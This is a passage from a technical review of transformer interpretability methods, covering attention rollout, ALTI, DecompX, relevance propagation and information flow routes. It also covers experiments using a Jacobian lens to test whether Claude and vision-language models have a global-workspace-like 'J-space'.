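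The table shows two of the tests on BERT. The first score is how much the probability of the predicted class fell when the researchers removed the highest-ranked tokens. The second is how much it fell when they kept only those tokens. A good method scores high on the first and low on the second. Integrated gradients, included for comparison, averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

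| Method | Film reviews, removed | Film reviews, kept | Verb number, removed | Verb number, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

GlobEnc agreed well with gradients in its own tests but did worse than integrated gradients in Ferrando and colleagues' tests. Rollout did badly there even on verb number, although the sentences came from the same collection on which it had closely matched the effects of removing words in Abnar and Zuidema's model. That model was a small network trained only for this task, whereas Ferrando and colleagues used a larger one first trained on general text. Rollout's best result evidently does not carry over to other models.

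### Carrying vectors instead of shares

All the methods so far reduce each step to a single number, so they cannot show whether the second step passed on the information copied in the first. A head in layer 1 might copy the plurality of "plates" to "in", and a head in layer 2 might attend strongly from "cupboard" to "in" but copy only the information that "in" is a preposition. Both steps have large shares, so their product is large, although nothing from "plates" reached "cupboard" by this path.

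*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by keeping the vectors. It splits the vector at each position into one piece per input token and passes every piece through the model's matrices, head by head. In the example, the piece from "plates" would vanish at the second head, because that head's matrices do not read plurality. After the last layer, the pieces also go through the classifier, which gives each token a positive or negative contribution to each class's score. These contributions add up to the score.

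Feed-forward networks are the hard part, because they are nonlinear. A common kind of unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. DecompX multiplies every piece of the input by the same factor, the unit's output divided by its input. If one token supplies 3 and another −1, the input is 2, the factor is 1 and both pieces pass through unchanged. If the second token supplies −4 instead, the input is −1 and the output is 0, so both pieces become 0. The second token then gets no credit at this unit, although the unit would have output 3 without it. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule because it is simple and the pieces still add up exactly to the unit's output. The rule records what passed through the unit but misses the influence a token has by blocking something.

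DecompX still did well in removal tests. When the researchers masked the tokens that each method ranked highest, BERT's accuracy on film reviews averaged 40.8% with DecompX, 57.7% with ALTI, 64.5% with integrated gradients and 67.1% with GlobEnc. When they kept only the top 10% of tokens chosen by DecompX, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points from 92.9%. With the best competing methods, it fell by 7.3 and 15.6 points. Leaving out the classifier weakened DecompX more than leaving out the feed-forward networks, so part of its advantage comes from tracing information through the classifier to the prediction, which ALTI and GlobEnc don't do.

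*Value Zeroing*, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the output of the whole layer changes, so it doesn't need to approximate the feed-forward network. The method still covers only one layer, and Modarressi and colleagues criticise the paper for using rollout to combine the layers.

DecompX also treats the attention weights as given, so it can miss influence that works by directing attention. The first "Ada" in the "Ada Byron" example has this kind of influence, and so does the broadcast in He and Wu's model.

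### Working back from the answer

An image may contain both a cat and a dog. Rollout produces the same map whether the question is why the model recognised the cat or why it recognised the dog, because the attention weights are the same. It also has no way to represent evidence against a class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, addressed both problems by starting from the score for one class:

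$$\bar A=I+\text{mean over heads of}\,(\nabla A\odot R)^{+}$$

In this formula, $\nabla A$ holds the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, $R$ holds each weight's relevance, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The plus sign means negative results become zero. The method then multiplies the tables $\bar A$ across layers. Because it multiplies the gradients by the relevances before averaging the heads, a head that makes no difference to the class score has little effect on the result.

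The relevances come from layer-wise relevance propagation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes how the method starts with the score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays the same. In residual connections this can produce extreme values. If a layer adds 100 and −99 to get 1, a relevance of 1 is divided into 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues added a normalisation to limit such values. Some early versions for transformers skipped the feed-forward networks, so a method that works backwards does not necessarily cover every part of the network.

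Chefer and colleagues tested their method on 50,000 images by gradually masking pixels. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, the model's summary accuracy score (lower is better) was 17.0 for their method, 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for raw weights in the last layer. A version of their method that used only the last layer scored 18.0. Most of the improvement over raw weights thus came from gradients and relevance, and tracing back through the other layers added little. Their maps also overlapped better with the outlines of objects (62.0% against 55.4% for rollout), but this mainly tests plausibility, since a model may recognise a boat partly by the water around it.

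Setting negative values to zero discards evidence against a class. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, kept the negative gradients in a related method. In images with two kinds of object, the target's region was positive, the other object's region was negative, and the background was less noisy. In images with only one kind of object, the maps became hard to interpret. Replacing the gradients with their absolute values produced maps that no longer distinguished between classes. Most of this evidence is example images, so it supports keeping the sign but does not establish that the method is more faithful overall.

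The removal scores for ALTI and DecompX come from classifiers the size of BERT, and Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to test even GPT-2. More recent work gives reasons not to treat such rankings as final. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that relevance propagation for transformers had lacked a way to attribute relevance to token positions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) concerns disagreement between relevance propagation and leave-one-out scores, which come from removing single tokens. This disagreement does not by itself show which method is wrong, because leave-one-out scores miss redundant words.

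### Routes through individual heads

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, identify both the input tokens that matter to a prediction and the path their information took. They start at the vector that produces the prediction, score everything that fed into it with ALTI's measure of closeness, and keep only what exceeds a threshold. They repeat this for each earlier vector that remains until they reach the input. They treat each attention head's connections separately instead of averaging the heads, and they also count each feed-forward network as a connection.

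One test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found the heads responsible by activation patching, which replaces internal vectors with those from a contrasting sentence. The routes consisted largely of the same heads, plus several that were active in almost every case. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for contrasting sentences with three different names. They apparently did general work that the model needs for either sentence, such as attending to the previous token.

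In a second task, GPT-2 had to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Patching studies had used sentences with "01" in place of "32" as the contrast. In the routes, the same heads were important for "01", which makes sense because the model still has to avoid "00". But with "00" as the contrast, the heads that compare numbers became less important. The choice of contrast therefore affects which heads a patching experiment identifies, so a method that doesn't need one has an advantage.

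The routes are also fast to compute, taking 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both approaches to study multilingual models, notes that the routes tend to include more generic components and form larger circuits. A threshold can also remove too much. At 0.03, one of the values Ferrando and Voita used, it would remove thirty connections with a share of 0.02 each, although together they supplied 60% of the vector. Like DecompX, the method treats the attention weights as constants.

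### What a complete trace would leave open

Even a trace without any of these faults would start from one output. A trace back from "are" could show that "plates" supplied most of the support for a plural verb, but not whether the model could also have used the plurality to choose between "it" and "them" in the next sentence, or to answer a question about how many plates there were. A content poised for use in Block's sense, but not yet in use, would score zero in a trace of the current output.

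Traces of several outputs would be better evidence. If "plates" mattered for the verb, the pronoun and the answer to a question, then several processes used information from that word. They might still have read it separately, each through its own heads, without anything like a shared workspace. Ferrando and Voita's routes could help because they include the intermediate vectors. If there were a workspace, we would expect the routes to pass through a common vector before they divide. But one vector can hold many contents, and the verb might depend on its information about plurality while the answer depends on its information about crockery. To find out whether the outputs share a content, a researcher would have to change only that content and check whether all the outputs change accordingly. When He and Wu replaced a single packet, the answers of all three receiving modules changed in this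 way.

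## Experiments that test for access directly

He and Wu had built their workspace, so they could change one packet and watch three receivers respond. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes similar tests on Claude, a transformer with no built-in workspace. Gurnee and colleagues therefore first had to identify which of Claude's internal states might belong to a workspace, and they did this without using its attention weights.

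### The Jacobian lens

Access includes availability for report, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for states that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either at once or later in the text. They took the residual stream vector at one position in a middle layer and calculated how a small change in it would alter the final-layer vectors at that position and every later one. The result is a table called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of a final vector for a small change in one number of the middle vector. Averaging these tables over positions and over 1,000 short texts produced one table $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. To read a state $h$, the lens computes

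$$\text{lens}(h)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

where norm is the model's usual normalisation and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns its last vector into a score for every token. This gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary.

The averaging matters because a state can raise a word's score in one text for reasons specific to that text. For example, raising one number in the middle vector might add 2 to the score of "spider" in nearly every text, while raising another might add 4 in half of the texts and subtract 4 in the rest. The first effect averages to about 2 and the second to 0, so the lens keeps only the first.

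Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The J-space consists of every vector you can make by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a state is the sum of this kind closest to that state, and the remainder is the rest of the state.

A small change to a vector can also shift attention weights in later layers, and the standard lens includes the effects of those shifts. The researchers got similar results when they recalculated the lens with all attention weights frozen, so the shifts have little effect on the results.

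### Swapping one content for another

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. The researchers swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the residual stream, leaving the rest unchanged, and Claude answered "Rugby".

Some such effect was expected, since the lens selects directions by their effects on output words. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more for report than other representations of the same concept. They obtained concept vectors another way, by recording the residual stream just before Claude replied to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of each vector typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variance. They then swapped either that part or the remainder, scaling both changes to the same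 size.

They ran a similar test on reasoning, with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude has to work out that the animal is a spider, and "spider" appears in the lens although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. To compare with the remainder, the researchers again found the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging states over prompts that implied the same concept.

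| What they swapped | Report: new item among the top five answers | Reasoning: new answer in first place |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers kept the concept's J-space part at its original values, so later layers could not rebuild the new concept there. Most of the remainder's small effect then disappeared, which suggests that the remainder had worked by putting the new concept back into the J-space.

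Scaling the two changes to equal size favours the J-space part, which accounts for 6% to 7% of the variance and so is normally only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. But the scaling cannot explain the whole difference, because in another report experiment the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. The objection that the lens was bound to find whatever drives output words applies less to the reasoning results. A "spider" vector might have contained some of the answer "8", but swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself.

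The spider example also shows a limit of attention maps. The word "spider" isn't in the prompt, so the map has no entry for it. A later head could read the concept from the position of "webs", but the map would show this as attention to "webs".

### One content, several uses

Since access requires more than one use, Gurnee and colleagues also applied the same swap to different questions about the same thing. When they replaced "France" with "China", Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to fit China.

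The full test covered sixteen questions, four each about countries, months, animals and numbers, with twelve swaps per question. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries but none of 48 worked for numbers. Swaps failed more often when the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space. Claude may process small numbers outside the workspace, or its representation of them may not line up with the vectors for number words.

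The swap result is good evidence that different processes can read the same format, but weaker evidence that they read a single shared vector. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the swap could not have changed more than one answer if each type of question drew on its own copy of the country. But the researchers made the swap at every position and across a band of layers, so it would have changed several copies at once if they all used the same direction.

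Another experiment tested whether a content could remain available until it was needed. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while Claude was reading the user's message. Claude named the implanted concept in most trials, and it produced the word only at the point in its response where it had to say what it had detected. This is close to what Block means by "poised", because the content was available for report before anything used it.

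### Influence without access

Claude predicted an adjective without "adjective" appearing in the lens, and it also continued passages in the right tense, with British spelling or with a plural. Each property guided the next word whether or not the question asked for it, but its name appeared in the lens at few or no positions when the question didn't.

A test with line lengths goes further by adding a swap. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages broken into short lines. Claude has to track the number of characters in the current line to continue such a passage, and it broke its lines at about the right place. Yet no number words appeared in the lens, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked Claude how long the line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When Claude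 had to give only the first letter of the count, the swap changed "F" to "S". The pattern held across eleven passages.

The character count influenced Claude's output in every case, but it entered the J-space only when Claude had to report it or do something new with it. A successful removal experiment would have shown that the count mattered to the line break, but not that it was available for anything else.

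Conversely, a content can be in the J-space while the current output draws on information from elsewhere. With passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether Claude had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a switch of language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language Claude named to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued in Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. This result is less conclusive than the one for line lengths, because the researchers made the swap only at the words of the question, and Claude could still read the Spanish passage itself.

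Removing J-space contents altogether also affected some tasks much more than others. At each position, the researchers deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors over a band of layers, except those for words Claude was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

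A model can need the same content at different depths for different uses. One prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude could still name the country after the "France" vector was deleted from the early workspace layers. But when it had to name a country that the sentence did not describe, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often as before the deletion. Across 63 such items, Claude needed the concept early in the J-space to avoid it, but not to name it.

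### How much fits at once

According to workspace theories, contents compete for limited room. To measure the limit, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which words were among the top 25 in the lens. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were in the top 25 at a time, and this number stayed flat as the list grew. The count includes words found in any of the workspace layers, and a single layer had only one or two.

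Lists from one category behaved differently. A few animals were enough to make nearly all 80 animal words appear in the lens, including ones Claude had not yet read. No head could have given the unread words any attention weight, because they were not yet in the text. The researchers interpret the whole group as a representation of the shared category. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animal words soon disappeared from the lens.

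This competition doesn't work like a softmax, in which any gain for one position is a loss for the rest. When Claude copied a sentence while holding two concepts in mind, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, the two hardly interfered. At tokens where one was in the lens, the other was also there 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that took the two from separate prompts. When one of the tasks was a sum, the overlap was only 9%, compared with 29% in the control. Whether a content is excluded seems to depend on both the kind of task and the number of contents. Gurnee and colleagues claim only "some degree of competition".

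A further experiment looked for the all-or-none entry that neuronal workspace theory predicts. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, the researchers replaced the country's name with a blend of two countries' initial vectors. They used sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences and varied the blend from one country to the other. In early layers, the internal state changed in proportion to the blend. From 38% of the way through the network, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other as the blend changed. Even with the most ambiguous blend, the J-space part usually settled on one country by about halfway through the network, though which country varied between sentences.

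The rest of the state also became all-or-none, though somewhat later and less sharply. Because sudden transitions are not unique to J-space contents, seeing one is not enough to show that a content has entered the workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research and think the J-space meets their criterion of global availability. An early draft had reported about 25 active concepts at a time. This seemed to them too many for a human-like workspace, since most estimates of working memory are three or four items. They suggested that many of the 25 were facets of a single idea, and they accept the later list experiments as evidence for this. They still see the transformer's lack of recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain. A brain can sustain a content by passing signals in loops, whereas a transformer processes each token in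 one pass from the first layer to the last. Anthropic's researchers also acknowledge this difference and add that they found no clearly separate input modules of the kind workspace theory describes.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests that do not rely on verbal report. According to their theory, people need conscious access to link two events separated by a gap, but not to link events that overlap. The equivalent test for Claude used sequences in which the first word determined the last, with a varying number of distractors in between. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired completion over longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. The result is promising because the test was designed for a purpose other than finding sayable words. The commentary is well informed but not fully independent,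 because Dehaene and Naccache wrote it during an exchange with the Anthropic team, which ran some of its analyses in response to their questions.

### Contents that no single word names

The lens has one vector per token, but many concepts span several tokens. When Claude had to infer "photosynthesis", the lens showed only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this by averaging Claude's states just before a given word would naturally come next, which yields a vector for words of any length. They also point out that the lens returns a bag of words, so it can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" together without showing how they are related. A content missing from the lens may therefore still be in the workspace in a form that the lens can't show.

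Huang and Wang had the same problem with images, since a picture of a bicycle gives the lens no word to find. They built a version of the lens for models that answer questions about images, and tested nine such models from three families. They also represented each concept with a set of directions instead of one. Some sets contained directions for different forms of the name, such as "bike" and "bicycles". Others contained the J-lens directions that best reconstructed the state, which included "maple" for the Canadian flag.

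To test selection, they took 100 photographs, each with three chosen objects, and wrote a question about each object without naming it. A trial counted as a success only if the requested object ranked above the other two for all three questions at the same layer. A readout that did not depend on the question would score zero, because the same object would rank first every time. The score was close to zero in the early layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and rose sharply in the layers that Huang and Wang identified as a workspace, so the question determined which object became readable there. The score rose much less when they replaced the photograph with a grey image, so the effect did not come mainly from hints in the questions.

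They then tested whether the model uses this content. With the Canadian flag in view, swapping the name "Canada" for "Australia" changed the answer about the country, but the model still gave the capital as Ottawa. Swapping 25 directions per country changed the capital to Canberra. Across many pairs of flags, swapping five directions chosen by reconstruction redirected nearly every answer about the capital, whereas swapping about eight word forms redirected fewer than half. The name alone evidently captures only part of what the model uses. But the successful sets were chosen to reproduce as much as possible of what distinguishes one country from others, so their success is weaker evidence for a specifically verbal workspace.

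A single set of directions also affected several kinds of answers. With larger sets, the same kind of swap redirected most answers about currency, continent and other facts, although it often failed for telephone codes. In one example, swapping Ireland for Tunisia changed the capital from Dublin to Tunis and the currency code from EUR to TND.

In a second pair of tests, Huang and Wang checked whether the country's directions were sufficient and necessary for the correct capital. To test sufficiency, they copied the directions from a run with the flag into a run with a grey image. With the largest set of directions, the model then gave the right capital in about 85% of cases. To test necessity, they replaced the directions in the flag run with those from the grey run. The directions were both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases, apparently because the model had other ways to reach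 the capital. A content can therefore be available for use even when removing it does not change the answer.

Other research suggests that the J-space is not always the part of a model's internal state that affects its behavior. Huang and Wang describe work by Kawada and Kellis on whether a model accepts an answer supplied in the prompt. Kawada and Kellis split the internal states of Llama and Qwen models into the part the lens could reconstruct and the remainder, and swapped each part between runs that accepted the answer and runs that did not. Swapping the reconstructed part left the acceptance rate unchanged, while swapping the remainder lowered it. This is the opposite of the pattern in Claude's reports and reasoning. Accepting an answer may be an automatic process, like breaking a line, or the lens may miss some widely available contents. The experiment does not distinguish between these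 explanations.

### Finding the heads that relay J-space content

If Claude reports "lightning" many tokens after the researchers implanted the concept, attention must have carried it there, because only attention moves information between positions. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by examining what each head copies. Like Elhage and colleagues, they used each head's combined value and output matrix.

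The researchers scored every head in the workspace layers on two measures. *Gain* is the length of the matrix's output for a J-lens vector, relative to its output for a random direction. *Label preservation* is how well the vector keeps its identity. If "lightning" goes in and the output is closer to "lightning" than to any other J-lens vector, the head scores 1 for that word. If two other words are closer, it scores 1/3. They subtracted the score for random directions, so a head that copies everything gets no credit. They ranked the heads on both measures, judged each by its worse rank and kept the best 1%.

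Both measures depend only on the model's fixed parameters and use no attention weights, so the researchers could have computed them without running Claude on any text.

They then zeroed the outputs of these heads and compared the effects with those of disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Intact | Relaying heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
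| Rate of reporting an implanted concept | 0.54 | 0.09 | Slightly higher than intact |
| Share of the top 25 lens words that remain, in the most affected layers | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the top next-token prediction changes | 0% | 5% | 2% |

The large drop in reports is hard to attribute to general damage, because the most likely next token stayed the same at 95% of positions. These heads evidently matter much more for making a content available later than for ordinary prediction. But as in Khan and colleagues' tests on Laya, disabling a head removes everything it does, including any copying from outside the J-space.

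The model's other parameters support the same conclusion. J-lens vectors match the value and output matrices of heads far better than ordinary directions do, but they match the query and key matrices less well. Heads therefore seem mainly to move J-space content around, and less often to use it to determine where they attend. Feed-forward networks also write in J-space directions, especially in the later workspace layers, so a content could enter there without any head having just delivered it.

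The researchers did not compare attention weights with entry into the J-space on the same cases in any of these experiments. The implanted concepts would make such a comparison fairly simple. Since Claude reported them in only about half of the trials, one could measure how much weight the relaying heads gave to the positions where "lightning" had been added, and check whether it was higher when the word later appeared in the lens and in the report. One could then do the same for the other heads. If only the relaying heads' weights differed between successful and failed trials, a high weight would be good evidence of access in those few heads, which researchers can identify beforehand. If the relaying heads' weights were the same in both, as the weights were when Qwen obeyed or disobeyed an instruction to avoid a word, one could not tell whether the content had become available even from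 the weights of the heads that carry it.
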